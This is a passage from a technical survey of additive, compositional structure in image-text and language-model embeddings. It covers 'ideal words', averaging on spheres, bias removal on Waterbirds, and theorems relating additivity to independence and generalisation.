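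But all the red captions contain the word "red", so the pattern could come from the spelling. Trager and colleagues tested this by embedding the same captions with an untrained encoder with random weights. Captions built from repeated words still formed roughly regular shapes. The set "king, queen, man, woman, boy, girl" and the set of countries and their capitals did so only after training. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* reports the same split between factors that correspond to words in the string and factors that don't, as well as a case in which training destroyed an initial pattern. Regular shapes for "red car" and "red house" are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to represent red separately. The examples that became regular only after training are better evidence, but there are only a few of them.

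The team also measured residuals for the captions of two image collections. MIT-States has everyday things in various states, such as an old clock, and UT Zappos has shoes of various types and materials. The mean squared residual was 0.23 for MIT-States and 0.16 for UT Zappos, and the mean squared distance between two captions was 0.78 and 0.58, respectively. That distance is twice the variance, so R² was only about 0.41 for MIT-States and 0.45 for UT Zappos. Some caution is warranted because the untrained encoder's figures on UT Zappos, a residual of 0.10 and a distance of 0.14, are inconsistent. That distance implies a variance of 0.07, and the mean squared residual of the best additive fit cannot exceed the variance. Additivity was measurably weaker in sets that included idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple".

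### Using ideal words to label and search images

An additive label makes classification cheaper. The inner product of an image embedding x with a composed label splits into

x·m + x·u(attribute) + x·u(object).

The first term is the same for every label, so the best pair combines the best attribute with the best object. On MIT-States, 360 vectors (115 for attributes and 245 for objects) replace 28,175 captions. Trager and colleagues compared three kinds of label: full captions such as "an image of an old clock", separate captions for each word ("image of an old object", "image of a clock"), and ideal words.

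| Accuracy | Full captions | Separate real words | Ideal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, pair | 7.7% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| MIT-States, attribute | 16.2% | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| MIT-States, object | 47.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos, pair | 12.4% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| UT Zappos, attribute | 17.1% | 10.3% | 19.2% |
| UT Zappos, object | 55.7% | 51.0% | 55.3% |

Surprisingly, the approximation beat the captions it approximates on MIT-States. A likely reason is that some of the 28,175 captions lie close to a given image by chance, and averaging over hundreds of captions cancels out these chance matches. UT Zappos has only 16 materials and 12 shoe types, so each average covers far fewer captions, and the full captions did better on pairs. The ideal words beat the real ones in every row, which supports the idea that the contribution of "old" to a caption is better estimated from many captions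 containing it than from a caption about an "old object".

Averaging can also remove an unwanted association. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of landbirds and waterbirds on land and water backgrounds, and classifiers tend to rely on the background. Trager and colleagues put sentences such as "This is a picture of a forest." in front of "This is a picture of a waterbird." and averaged the resulting embeddings over the backgrounds. If the embeddings are additive, the background vectors cancel and only the bird vector remains. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%. An existing method, which projects out the background directions and then adjusts the result, reached 68.8% but had a lower average accuracy (84.5% against 88.0%). On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise hair colour regardless of gender. Averaging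 raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 83.9%, compared with 76.1% for the existing method, but average accuracy fell by two points.

The next experiment combined vectors from images and text. The task was to find a picture of one particular garment, given five example photographs of it and a description of the scene. For someone's own shirt, Trager and colleagues built the query

text("a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch") − mean image(shirts) + mean image(this shirt).

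The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right picture always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. On the fashion dataset DeepFashion2, the formula scored 37.0, compared with 28.4 for PALAVRA, a method that trains a new word for each garment, and 17.6 for the text alone. Without the subtraction, the formula's score fell to 22.1. Subtracting one image average from the other keeps what is special about this shirt and cancels what all the shirt pictures share, including the modality gap between images and text. The test set was small, with 221 images of 50 garments.

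Trager and colleagues also fed ideal words to the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the text encoder's vectors for the whole prompt, taken before CLIP's final projection. With the ordinary prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the meaning of "green". With ideal words averaged over five colours and four objects, the generator drew houses that were green. When they instead computed "green" from houses alone and scaled it up, the pictures looked more and more like greenhouses, because this vector included the interaction term for "green" and "house".

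Colour vectors from one grid also worked with object vectors from another grid that shared no words with it, although the object vectors had to be doubled. A third factor worked when it was simple ("on the beach", "on a street") but failed for "underwater" and "in a volcano". The evidence is a few sets of pictures, which Trager and colleagues say they did not select and offer as a qualitative check.

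### Why images are harder to average

A caption can mention only a red car, but a photograph of one also shows a road, a sky and perhaps a driver. In *Not Only Text*, Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) treat this extra content as noise and average the embeddings of many photographs of each combination of concepts. The four Waterbirds combinations of bird and background formed an irregular figure when each was represented by one picture, but came close to a parallelogram when each was averaged over 30.

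Missing combinations are a harder problem, since a photo collection may contain no blue apples. Berasi and colleagues average over whatever combinations exist, counting each one once, so a thousand red apples don't outweigh ten red cars. But missing combinations can still skew the result. Suppose the embeddings are perfectly additive, with the red car at (0, 0), the red house at (1, 0) and the green car at (0, 2), but the collection has no green house. The red average is (0.5, 0) and the green average is (0, 2), so the estimated step from red to green is (−0.5, 2) instead of (0, 2), which includes a shift from house toward car. A joint regression on the three points would recover the right step.

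The failures that Berasi and colleagues found look like this kind of error. When they turned their vectors back into pictures with an image generator, "inflated" also produced round objects and "boat" also produced water. Other sums came out close to a different concept, such as a zebra for tiger plus horse and a bear for dog plus forest. Many others worked, including combinations absent from the training images, and scaling the vector for "burnt" made a pizza more or less burnt.

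### Adding vectors on a sphere

CLIP compares only the directions of embeddings, so Berasi and colleagues add concept vectors on the unit sphere. They call the resulting embeddings geodesically decomposable, after geodesics, the shortest paths on a curved surface. The procedure resembles drawing a flat map that touches a globe at one point, adding arrows on the map, and transferring their sum back to the globe.

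The point of contact μ is the intrinsic mean, the point on the sphere with the smallest average squared distance to the embeddings, where distance is the angle in radians. The logarithmic map takes an embedding h to the flat tangent space at μ:

Log(h) = θ (h − (μ·h)μ) / |h − (μ·h)μ|, where θ = arccos(μ·h).

The arrow points from μ towards h and its length is the angle between them. The exponential map goes back:

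Exp(v) = cos(|v|) μ + sin(|v|) v / |v|.

For example, let μ = (1, 0, 0). The embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.93 radians from μ, so its arrow is (0, 0.93, 0). If the arrow for an attribute is (0, 0.5, 0) and the arrow for an object is (0, 0, 0.5), their sum is (0, 0.5, 0.5), which the exponential map takes to about (0.76, 0.46, 0.46), a vector of length 1. Adding the sum directly to μ would give (1, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.22.

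In the tangent space, the method is again averaging. Each photograph gets an arrow. The arrow for a combination is a weighted average over its photographs, and the arrow for "red" is the plain average over all the red combinations that occur. The weights come from CLIP. For a photograph with embedding h and a caption y for its combination, the weight is

exp(h·y / t) / (sum of the same expression over all photographs of that combination),

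so pictures that match their label well count for more. The temperature t sets how strongly, and Berasi and colleagues tuned it on validation data. The supplement to *Not Only Text* (2025) shows that the weighting contributes little, since equal weights lowered the main score only from 13.9 to 13.6 on UT Zappos and from 8.6 to 8.2 on MIT-States.

That score is the area under a curve that plots a method's accuracy on seen combinations against its accuracy on unseen ones, and higher is better. The flat version uses the same averages without the two maps.

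| Data and model | Full captions | Image vectors, flat | Image vectors, on the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT Zappos, CLIP | 4.4 | 0.9 | 13.9 |
| UT Zappos, SigLIP | 24.6 | 1.6 | 24.7 |
| MIT-States, CLIP | 11.1 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| MIT-States, SigLIP | 22.2 | 3.6 | 11.9 |

The spherical version did better than the flat one in every comparison, but on MIT-States it did worse than captions. The exception was when every possible combination was allowed as an answer, where the spherical version scored 1.8 and captions 1.7. The large gain over captions on UT Zappos is partly due to extra information, because the image vectors come from labelled training photographs and the captions use none. UT Zappos had about 1,400 of these photographs per attribute, compared with 260 in MIT-States.

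Berasi and colleagues conclude that image embeddings "are not closely linearly decomposable" and that the curvature of the space matters. But their comparison changes the length of the labels as well as the geometry. The exponential map gives every composed label length 1, while flat sums vary in length, and a longer label gets a higher inner product. Suppose an image is at (0.6, 0.8), the correct label points in the same direction but has length 0.7, and a wrong label is at (0, 1). The wrong label then has the higher inner product with the image, 0.8 compared with 0.7. A fair test of curvature would also rescale the flat sums to length 1.

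The distortion from flattening looks modest by comparison. MIT-States images lie on average 0.78 radians from the centre. At that distance, the part of a flat vector at right angles to the mean is about 10% shorter than the arrow on the map. This alone seems unlikely to reduce a score from 8.6 to 2.0. For captions, which vary less in irrelevant ways, the flat version scored 8.2 on MIT-States and the spherical one 10.0.

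Other results suggest that flat addition works fairly well for images. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that sums of object vectors fit CLIP's embeddings of rendered two-object scenes with an R² of 0.75 to 0.84. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) finds "partial linear factorization" in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. These findings are compatible with flat sums classifying poorly, because sums can account for most of the variation and still miss the smaller differences that separate one label from another, as in the worked example.

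### Averaging away the background

The image vectors did best at removing unwanted associations. To classify birds, Berasi and colleagues used only the vectors for "landbird" and "waterbird". Each vector averaged land and water backgrounds equally, although the training photographs were split very unevenly between the two backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 44.4% with captions to 86.4%, and on CelebA from 74.4% to 87.5%. These results were slightly better than those of FairerCLIP, a method designed for this task (86.0% and 85.2%). An ordinary linear probe trained on the labelled images had a higher average accuracy on Waterbirds, 97.7%, but only 65.4% in the worst group. Using a quarter of the training photographs gave results within one percentage point of those from the full set.

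In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) built the same cancellation into the encoder. They pasted a cut-out object onto many random backgrounds, averaged the embeddings, and trained the encoder to produce that average for the object on any background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90%, even when the data for the final classifier contained no birds on the "wrong" background. When they replaced the averages with two arbitrary perpendicular vectors, one for each kind of bird, the encoder still scored 90.2% on artificial test images, but worst-group accuracy on real photographs fell as low as 11.7%.

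Zaazou and Thomas motivate their work with a direct test of additivity. Across 300,000 composite pictures, they measured the cosine similarity between the embedding of the whole picture and the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. It averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2, using encoders of the same size. These averages exaggerate how additive the embeddings are because, as Zaazou and Thomas note, image embeddings lie in a narrow cone. If any two unrelated images had a cosine similarity of 0.7, the test would give 0.76 without any additivity. Part of the difference between encoders may therefore reflect how narrow their cones are.

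### Flat, spherical and hyperbolic models

Some newer image-text models use hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin. This suits hierarchies, because a few general concepts can sit near the centre and many specific ones further out. Berasi and colleagues found that their method also worked on one such model, MERU, after they replaced the two maps with hyperbolic ones. *Compositionality with Primitives* (Vaish, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison. Its CLIP-B, MERU-B and HyCoCLIP-B models share the same network design and training data, so differences between them come from the space and the training objective. The model with a flat (Euclidean) space was DINOv2, which differs from the other three in many other ways and needed an add-on to handle captions.

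Vaish and colleagues also tested whether adding the vectors is necessary. They computed the image's similarity to the "old" and "clock" vectors separately and added the two scores, instead of composing the vectors and comparing the image with the result. They did this with vectors in the tangent space and with intrinsic means, which are averages computed in the curved space itself. The table gives the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen combinations in MIT-States, with all 28,175 combinations allowed as answers.

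| Model | Space | Full captions | Composed vectors | Separate scores, tangent space | Separate scores, intrinsic means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | Sphere | 4.6 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| MERU-B | Hyperbolic | 4.7 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| HyCoCLIP-B | Hyperbolic | 5.3 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| DINOv2 | Flat | 3.0 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Separate scoring was better for every model, and Vaish and colleagues conclude that composing pairs is unnecessary. Separate scoring is still closely related to ideal words. In a flat space, x·(a + o) = x·a + x·o, so the two procedures are the same without rescaling. They differ here because separate scoring uses cosines, which ignore the lengths of the attribute and object vectors, whereas in a sum the longer vector dominates. For the larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, separate scoring raised attribute accuracy on MIT-States from 18.4% to 20.6% and left object accuracy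 unchanged at about 44%, as one would expect if object vectors had been dominating the sums.

The geometry of the space made little difference to these results. With separate scores, CLIP-B and MERU-B are level, and HyCoCLIP-B's lead probably comes from its training, which explicitly covers how whole scenes relate to the objects in them. Geometry mattered more for removing bias. On Waterbirds, MERU-B reached 39.0% in the worst group with tangent vectors and 62.6% with intrinsic means, while CLIP-B reached 64.4% with either. Vaish and colleagues suggest that a flat approximation around the overall mean is too local for hyperbolic space and reintroduces background correlations.

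UT Zappos was again the exception. With ViT-L/14, composed vectors scored 16.4 there, while separate scoring in tangent space reached only 8.0. The shoe photographs look alike, and many materials occur with only a few types of shoe, so a combination carries information that its parts lack. Vaish and colleagues attributed the result to low variance and whitened the embeddings to increase it. Separate scoring with intrinsic means then did best for all five models, reaching 22.8 with ViT-L/14, but separate scoring in tangent space stayed below composed vectors in every model. Whitening also changes the angles between vectors, so the experiment does not isolate variance as the cause.

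DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so its results suggest that reusable attribute and object vectors can arise without language. They also show that a sphere does not suit every encoder. When Vaish and colleagues rescaled DINOv2's embeddings to length 1, its tangent-space score on MIT-States fell from 8.2 to 4.7.

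## Why trained models might represent concepts additively

CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings are partly additive, although CLIP's training does not explicitly reward this. Researchers have offered two main explanations. The first is based on the statistics of the data. If a model treats colour and object as independent, it has to add their vectors. The second is based on how models handle new combinations. If a model recognises blue apples after seeing only apples of other colours and other blue things, it must keep colour and object in separate parts of the embedding. Both explanations come with proofs, but they apply to trained models only if their premises hold.

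### Independent factors make shifts equal

Trager and colleagues derive additivity for models that score captions against images by an inner product. Write h for the embedding of a caption and x for the embedding of an image, with CLIP's learned scale absorbed into h. CLIP models the probability of a caption given an image and of an image given a caption, and makes both proportional to exp(h·x). Only one joint distribution fits both:

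log p(caption, image) = h·x + c,

where c is a constant. Now write one caption for every combination of a colour and an object. The theorem is that these caption embeddings are additive exactly when colour and object are conditionally independent given the image. In other words, for someone who has seen the image, learning the object gives no further information about the colour.

Additivity directly implies independence. If h = m + u(colour) + u(object), then exp(h·x) is a product of a term for the colour and a term for the object, and when probabilities factor this way, colour and object are independent.

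For the other direction, suppose that an image gives red a probability of 0.8 and blue 0.2, and gives car 0.9 and house 0.1. If colour and object are independent, the red car gets 0.72, the blue car 0.18, the red house 0.08 and the blue house 0.02. Red is four times as likely as blue for both objects, so

[h(red, car) − h(blue, car)]·x = log 4 = [h(red, house) − h(blue, house)]·x.

The difference between the two shifts therefore has an inner product of zero with x. Another image may give a number other than log 4, but the two sides are still equal. If the image embeddings span the whole space, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so the two shifts must be equal. Repeating this for every pair of colours and objects gives the full additive decomposition.

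The spanning assumption is mild. If the image embeddings occupy only a subspace, the shifts are equal after projection onto that subspace, and an interaction term orthogonal to it doesn't affect any probability. Residuals measured in the whole space may therefore include departures from additivity that don't affect the model's answers.

A more serious problem is that the theorem concerns the model's own probabilities, which need not match the real ones. An embedding has far fewer entries than there are images and captions, so the model cannot represent every joint distribution. CLIP's loss also doesn't quite estimate log p(caption, image). Wrong captions turn up in a batch as often as they occur in the data, so the loss is lowest when the inner product equals

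log [p(caption, image) / (p(caption) p(image))]

plus a constant. What has to split into a colour part and an object part is then the probability of the image given its colour and object. This amounts to the same thing if colours and objects are independent in the data as a whole, but in ordinary captions they are not, since most bananas are yellow.

Independence given the image is also a stronger condition than it seems. Suppose an image gives the red car a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three captions 0.01. Under exact independence with the same totals for each colour and object, the four probabilities would be about 0.960, 0.020, 0.020 and 0.0004, all within one percentage point of the actual ones. But the inner product of the blue-to-red shift with this image is log 97, or 4.6, for the car and log 1, or 0, for the house. Additivity depends on ratios between small probabilities,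 and training gives little information about these ratios because the unlikely captions rarely accompany the image.

Some pictures violate the premise. If a red car stands beside a blue house, "red car" and "blue house" both describe the picture, but "blue car" and "red house" do not, so the object determines the colour.

Because the theorem is an equivalence, a model without additive embeddings does not treat the concepts as independent. Additive sums explained less than half of the variation in CLIP's caption embeddings for MIT-States and UT Zappos, so CLIP does not treat everyday attributes and objects as independent. The theorem explains additivity only to the extent that the concepts are independent in the data and the model has learned this.

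### When the ranking is enough

Trager and colleagues also consider weaker conditions. Their model is mode-disentangled for the colours in an image if the same colour is the most likely one whichever object the caption mentions. Ideal words then pick the same colour as the full captions, because they are averages, and if red scores higher than every other colour for each object, it also scores higher on average. Large interaction terms can therefore leave the classification unchanged, which helps explain why ideal words labelled MIT-States images well even though they fit the captions poorly.

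Order-disentanglement requires the whole ranking of colours to be the same for every object. Trager and colleagues prove that caption embeddings must be exactly additive if this holds for each factor and the image embeddings cover every direction on the sphere. The blue-to-red shifts for car and house then have inner products of the same sign with every image embedding, so one shift must be a positive multiple of the other. The car-to-house shifts for blue and red are parallel for the same reason. The four caption embeddings therefore form a parallelogram, unless they all lie on one line, which would mean that the two factors were not really distinct.

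Agreement on rankings is weak evidence of additivity in CLIP because image embeddings lie in a narrow cone instead of covering the sphere. In the earlier four-point example, red moved the car by (1, 2) and the house by (1, −2). These two shifts rank red and blue in the same order for every image within about 26 degrees of the horizontal axis, on either side of the origin. If all images lay there, colour would be order-disentangled for all of them, even though the shifts are far from parallel.

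### Each missing interaction matches an independence

Complete independence is an extreme case. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, extend the theorem to partial independence by keeping track of the interaction terms. With gender and royalty as the factors, the four parts of the vector for "woman" are

- mean: ¼ (woman + man + queen + king)
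- gender: ¼ (woman − man + queen − king)
- royalty: ¼ (woman + man − queen − king)
- interaction: ¼ (woman − man − queen + king).

The parts add up to "woman" because everything else cancels. The interaction is zero exactly when woman − man = queen − king, the parallelogram of the classic analogy.

In a language model, the inner product of the interaction term with a context measures whether gender and royalty are independent in that context. Suppose that after "The throne passed to a young", "king" is four times as likely as "queen", but "man" and "woman" are equally likely. The two log-odds differ by log 4, so the interaction term cannot be zero. The parallelogram is exact only if no context produces such a difference.

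With three factors, the theorem allows structure that is only partly additive. Suppose the factors are colour, object and style (photograph or sketch), and colour and object are independent given the style. The colour-object term and the triple term then vanish, but the colour-style and object-style terms may remain. The photographs form one set of parallelograms and the sketches another. "Red" may point in different directions in the two sets, so a "red" vector estimated from photographs could be exact for photographs but wrong for sketches.

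The theorem also covers images and captions that share a list of factors. If each part of the caption depends only on the matching part of the image, then, for example, the colour term of an image embedding is orthogonal to the object term of a caption embedding. This relates image and caption embeddings without requiring an image's embedding to lie near its caption's.

Trager and colleagues note that the theorem applies only to the embeddings that enter the final softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, so it does not directly cover intermediate layers. They also note that it does not describe how training reaches such a solution.

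### What gradient descent adds

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, study training in models that predict the next word. They assume a list of hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and male. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is male. The word itself determines the value of every concept, so each word corresponds to one combination of values. The model has a freely adjustable vector for each context and each word, and it scores each context-word pair by the inner product of the two vectors.

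Their first result resembles the independence theorem. Suppose the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whatever values the other concepts take. Then every male-female shift has the same inner product with all of these contexts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the shifts are parallel when projected onto the span of these contexts. The projected shifts are also equal, because they have the same inner products with every vector in that span. Fully independent concepts meet the condition of constant odds, but Jiang and colleagues call it "stringent" for real language.

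Their main contribution concerns contexts that do determine the concept's value. After a context that implies "male", each female word should have almost no probability compared with its male partner. If a is the vector of such a context, b is the vector of one that implies "female", and s is the vector of a male word minus that of its female partner, the model has to make s·a very large and s·b very negative. For every word pair, s therefore has to separate the same two vectors, a and b.

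Many solutions exist, but gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the vectors to lower the loss, keeps lengthening s and turns it towards the max-margin solution, the one that leaves the widest possible gap between the two sides. That direction depends only on a and b. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), every shift turns towards (1, −1), because its starting value becomes negligible as it grows. If the context vectors are also trained, from orthogonal starting points of equal length, the context shift a − b lines up with s.

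This proves that the shifts become parallel but not that they become equally long, so it establishes directional linearity rather than an additive decomposition.

In simulations that went beyond the proof, Jiang and colleagues generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts and trained the vectors on the resulting data. The average cosine similarity between shifts for the same concept was at least 0.97, so directions can evidently become nearly parallel without the independence that exact additivity requires. In LLaMA-2, context shifts and word shifts for the same concept were also more closely aligned than those for different concepts, but their cosine similarities were much lower than in the simulations.

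The mechanism may be weaker in real models. The proof isolates one concept and two contexts, while in real training many concepts and contexts affect each vector at once. When Jiang and colleagues illustrated training on contexts about only two of three concepts, the shift for the second concept pointed in different directions depending on the value of the first. Real text also rarely makes a word impossible, and training stops long before the limit in the theorem. The argument also depends on vectors growing until their starting values no longer matter, but CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, and its encoders cannot adjust one caption's vector without affecting others.

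### From new combinations to additive parts

In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues assume that a model generalises to new combinations and ask what structure its embeddings must then have.

Their main theorem concerns k yes-or-no concepts, which give 2ᵏ combinations with one embedding each. For each concept, a readout (a linear probe w·h + b) is trained on some of the combinations and has to work on all of them. The theorem covers two families of training sets. The first contains every set with just over half of the combinations, or 513 of 1,024 for ten concepts. The second contains small sets made of an anchor combination and the k combinations that differ from it in one concept, or 11 combinations for ten concepts.

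The model has to meet three requirements. Divisibility means that the readouts leave some region of the space for every combination. Transferability means that readouts trained on any permitted set classify all the combinations correctly. Stability means that readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities at every input. If all three hold and gradient descent trains the readouts with the usual logistic loss, then

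h = u₁(value of concept 1) + … + uₖ(value of concept k),

and the shifts for different concepts are at right angles.

The proof relies on the same max-margin behaviour as the proof by Jiang and colleagues. Suppose the concepts include colour and size, and a small training set has a blue anchor and exactly one red item. The max-margin boundary lies halfway along the shortest line between the red and blue groups. This line has to start at the only red item, so that item lies exactly on the margin, where the score is +1 by convention. With a different anchor, any other combination can be the only item of its colour, and stability keeps the readout the same. So every red combination scores exactly +1 and every blue one exactly −1, whatever their sizes.

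The shortest line might still end at a mixture of several blue items, some of them of a different size. Comparing two training sets whose anchors differ only in colour rules this out. The line has the same length and direction in both sets, but it would have to run from a single size to a mixture of sizes in one and from a mixture to a single size in the other. This is possible only if the mixture contains none of the other size. The line therefore joins the red item to its exact blue counterpart, and the representation is additive because the shift between them is 2w/|w|² for every such pair. Changing the size leaves the colour score unchanged, so the size shift is at right angles to w and hence to the colour shift.

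Additivity alone doesn't guarantee that a classifier will correctly label a combination missing from its training set. Suppose the small blue object is at (0, 0), red adds (1, 0) and large adds (0.6, 1). These embeddings are additive, but the two shifts are 59 degrees apart. If the training set contains everything except the large red object, the max-margin boundary for colour is 5x − 3y = 2.5, and the large red object at (1.6, 1) falls on the correct side. If the training set instead leaves out the large blue object, the closest red and blue objects are the two small ones, so the boundary is x = 0.5 and the large blue object at (0.6, 1) is misclassified as red. If large added (0, 1) instead, both training sets would give the boundary x = 0.5 and no errors.

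Another learning method would not need orthogonality. It could calculate the missing embedding for large blue as small blue plus large red minus small red, and train the readout on that as well. Uselis and colleagues accept that additivity is enough in principle if the readouts are constructed this way. Max-margin training requires orthogonality, while additivity is useful more generally. For yes-or-no concepts, they also prove the converse, that additive and orthogonal embeddings guarantee transfer and stability under ordinary training.

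Divisibility alone sets a lower limit on the dimension d. Each yes-or-no concept has a flat boundary, and the boundaries of k concepts must cut the space into at least 2ᵏ regions, one for each combination. Two dimensions are too few for three concepts, because three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions and the concepts have eight combinations. In general, d must be at least k. The limit does not rise with the number of values per concept, because many values can lie along one line. It rises if each readout may give only two scores, one for a match and one for a mismatch. Ten concepts with 20 values each then need 191 dimensions instead of 10. In synthetic tests, training with ordinary cross-entropy came closest to the lower limit, while treating each value as a separate yes-or-no question took about twice as many dimensions. The limit applies only to concepts that occur in every combination,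 so a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if most of them never appear together.

### Is stability a reasonable requirement?

The proof relies mainly on stability. Without it, a readout only has to put each combination on the correct side of each boundary, so the embeddings can lie anywhere within their regions. Uselis and colleagues constructed cases where linear readouts classified every combination perfectly but the additive fit had an R² as low as 0.32.

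Uselis and colleagues defend stability on the grounds that retraining on another adequate sample shouldn't change how strongly a model prefers "cat" to "dog". This is sensible as a rough aim, but the theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, even at points in the space far from any real image. A model that labelled every new combination correctly, with 95% confidence after one round of training and 97% after another, would violate stability, though most people would say it generalises. The paper's title states that compositional generalization "requires" linear, orthogonal representations, but they prove this only for an idealised form of generalisation. They call stability an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work.

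The theory also assumes that the encoder stays fixed while the readouts are retrained on many different samples, but CLIP's developers trained the encoder once, on one collection of images. The theorem describes an encoder that would pass the test but doesn't explain why training would produce one. It also doesn't guarantee anything about a model that handles 90% of new combinations, and real encoders make errors.

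The assumption of a linear readout fits CLIP well, since caption embeddings act as linear classifiers of images. It fits a diffusion model or a multimodal language model less well, because later layers process the activations non-linearly. Uselis and colleagues count those layers as part of the encoder, but the conclusion then applies only to the vectors just before the last linear step.

### How close real encoders come

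Uselis and colleagues tested more than two dozen encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on sets of pictures that cover every combination of concept values. The main datasets were PUG-Animal (rendered animals on different backgrounds, four concepts), dSprites (simple coloured shapes, six concepts) and MPI3D (real objects in varied positions, seven concepts). Most of these concepts have more than two values, so the tests use a natural extension of the theorem.

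The researchers first restricted the embeddings to the directions that linear probes use for these concepts. They then whitened the embeddings so that a few large directions could not dominate the result. In one of their artificial examples, the second of two concepts had no effect on the embedding, yet R² was 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after. A moderate score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

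| | Trained encoders | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the additive fit | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Similarity of directions across concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Similarity of directions within a concept | 0.53 to 0.55 | Also higher than across concepts |

The baseline is a CLIP-type image encoder with random weights. Every trained model had a higher R² than this baseline on the same dataset, but still left much of the variation unexplained. The upper end of the baseline range shows that some of the additive structure is present without training.

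The similarities are average absolute cosines between the vectors for single values, such as "red" and "large", after subtracting each concept's mean. A similarity of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. Centring produces some of the contrast between the second and third rows. If a concept has two values, the centred vectors point in opposite directions and have an absolute cosine of 1. Three equally spaced values give 0.5 even if they share no common direction. The drop from 0.32 to about 0.1 across concepts is better evidence that training makes the directions more orthogonal. For embeddings of length 1, some of this orthogonality comes from geometry, because a parallelogram with all four corners on a sphere must be a rectangle.

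Uselis and colleagues related this structure to performance by training linear probes on 10% of the combinations and testing them on unseen ones. Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on all three datasets, and the untrained encoder scored lowest on both measures. The pattern held when they varied the share of combinations used for training, though accuracy rose less with R² where it was already close to perfect. The pattern also appeared when they used captions instead of trained probes.

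This agrees with the theory but doesn't establish that additivity causes generalisation. The encoders differ in size, training data and quality, and a better encoder could score higher on both measures for other reasons. The R² also depends on the trained probes, because the researchers computed it only in the directions these probes use. The test with captions partly addresses this problem.

DINO learns without captions, so its partly additive embeddings cannot be explained by words being independent given an image. The other explanation, based on generalisation, could apply to any encoder, whatever its training task.

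### Changing the training data

Varying the training data gives better evidence about causes than comparing finished models. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch on artificial pictures, each with two labelled concepts such as colour and shape. They controlled how many values each concept had, how many combinations included each value in training, and how many images showed each combination.

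The classifiers got better at recognising new combinations when the training data included more values and more combinations, but not when it only included more images of the same combinations. Their internal vectors became additive only when the data was highly diverse. With little diversity, the networks relied on accidental cues, and with moderate diversity, they separated the concepts but did not represent them additively. This supports the idea that a network learns additive vectors when memorising combinations no longer works.

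Uselis and colleagues also prove that, with additive embeddings, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. The reason is that known embeddings determine unknown ones:

h(green, square) = h(green, circle) − h(red, circle) + h(red, square).

Longer chains of the same kind reach the other cells of the grid, provided the known combinations link up. If half of the colours occur only with half of the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, no chain connects the two blocks, even if each value appears in two or more combinations.

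The tests deliberately favored the networks. The researchers chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations themselves, so the failures are more informative than the successes. Each picture contained one object, and labels identified the two concepts that mattered. Web data lack such labels and have large gaps. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-text pairs, most of the adjective-noun pairings the researchers checked never occurred, and "melted apple" was among those that were rare or missing. In the same kind of test, pretrained CLIP and DINO models did better than chance on new combinations but were not perfect, as expected if their embeddings are partly additive.

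### Structure that exists before training

Neither explanation covers the additivity of untrained networks, whose weights do not depend on any data. For captions, this additivity probably arises because a transformer starts with a separate vector for each word or word piece and mixes these vectors through its layers. With random weights, the mixing depends little on meaning, so replacing "blue" with "red" has a similar effect in most captions.

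Measurements by Trager and colleagues on MIT-States allow a rough comparison between untrained and trained text encoders. In the untrained encoder, the mean squared residual was 0.04 and the mean squared distance between two captions was 0.10, which gives an R² of about 0.2. The trained encoder's R² was about 0.41. The untrained figures are so small that rounding could put the estimate anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.33, but that whole range is below 0.41, so training seems to have increased additivity even for captions that share words.

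Trager and colleagues separated the influence of wording from that of the data in a small experiment in 2024. They trained a transformer to predict a third symbol from two others, each with ten possible values, and followed the size of the interaction terms during training. They did this for three kinds of data:

| Data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, one for each input symbol | Roughly additive | Additive |
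| Independent factors, scrambled across pairs of symbols | Not additive | Additive |
| No independent factors | Roughly additive in the symbols | Not additive |

In the first two cases, the factors were independent given the symbol to be predicted, so the theorem implies additive embeddings in the directions that affect the prediction. For the scrambled data, the researchers shuffled all the pairs of input symbols so neither symbol alone revealed a factor. The network still learned to represent the factors additively. In the last case, the network began with an additive pattern but lost it as it learned data that had no such structure.

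This is a clean demonstration, though on a tiny problem, that the statistics of the data can both create and remove additivity.

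## Concept algebra: subspaces of a diffusion model's score

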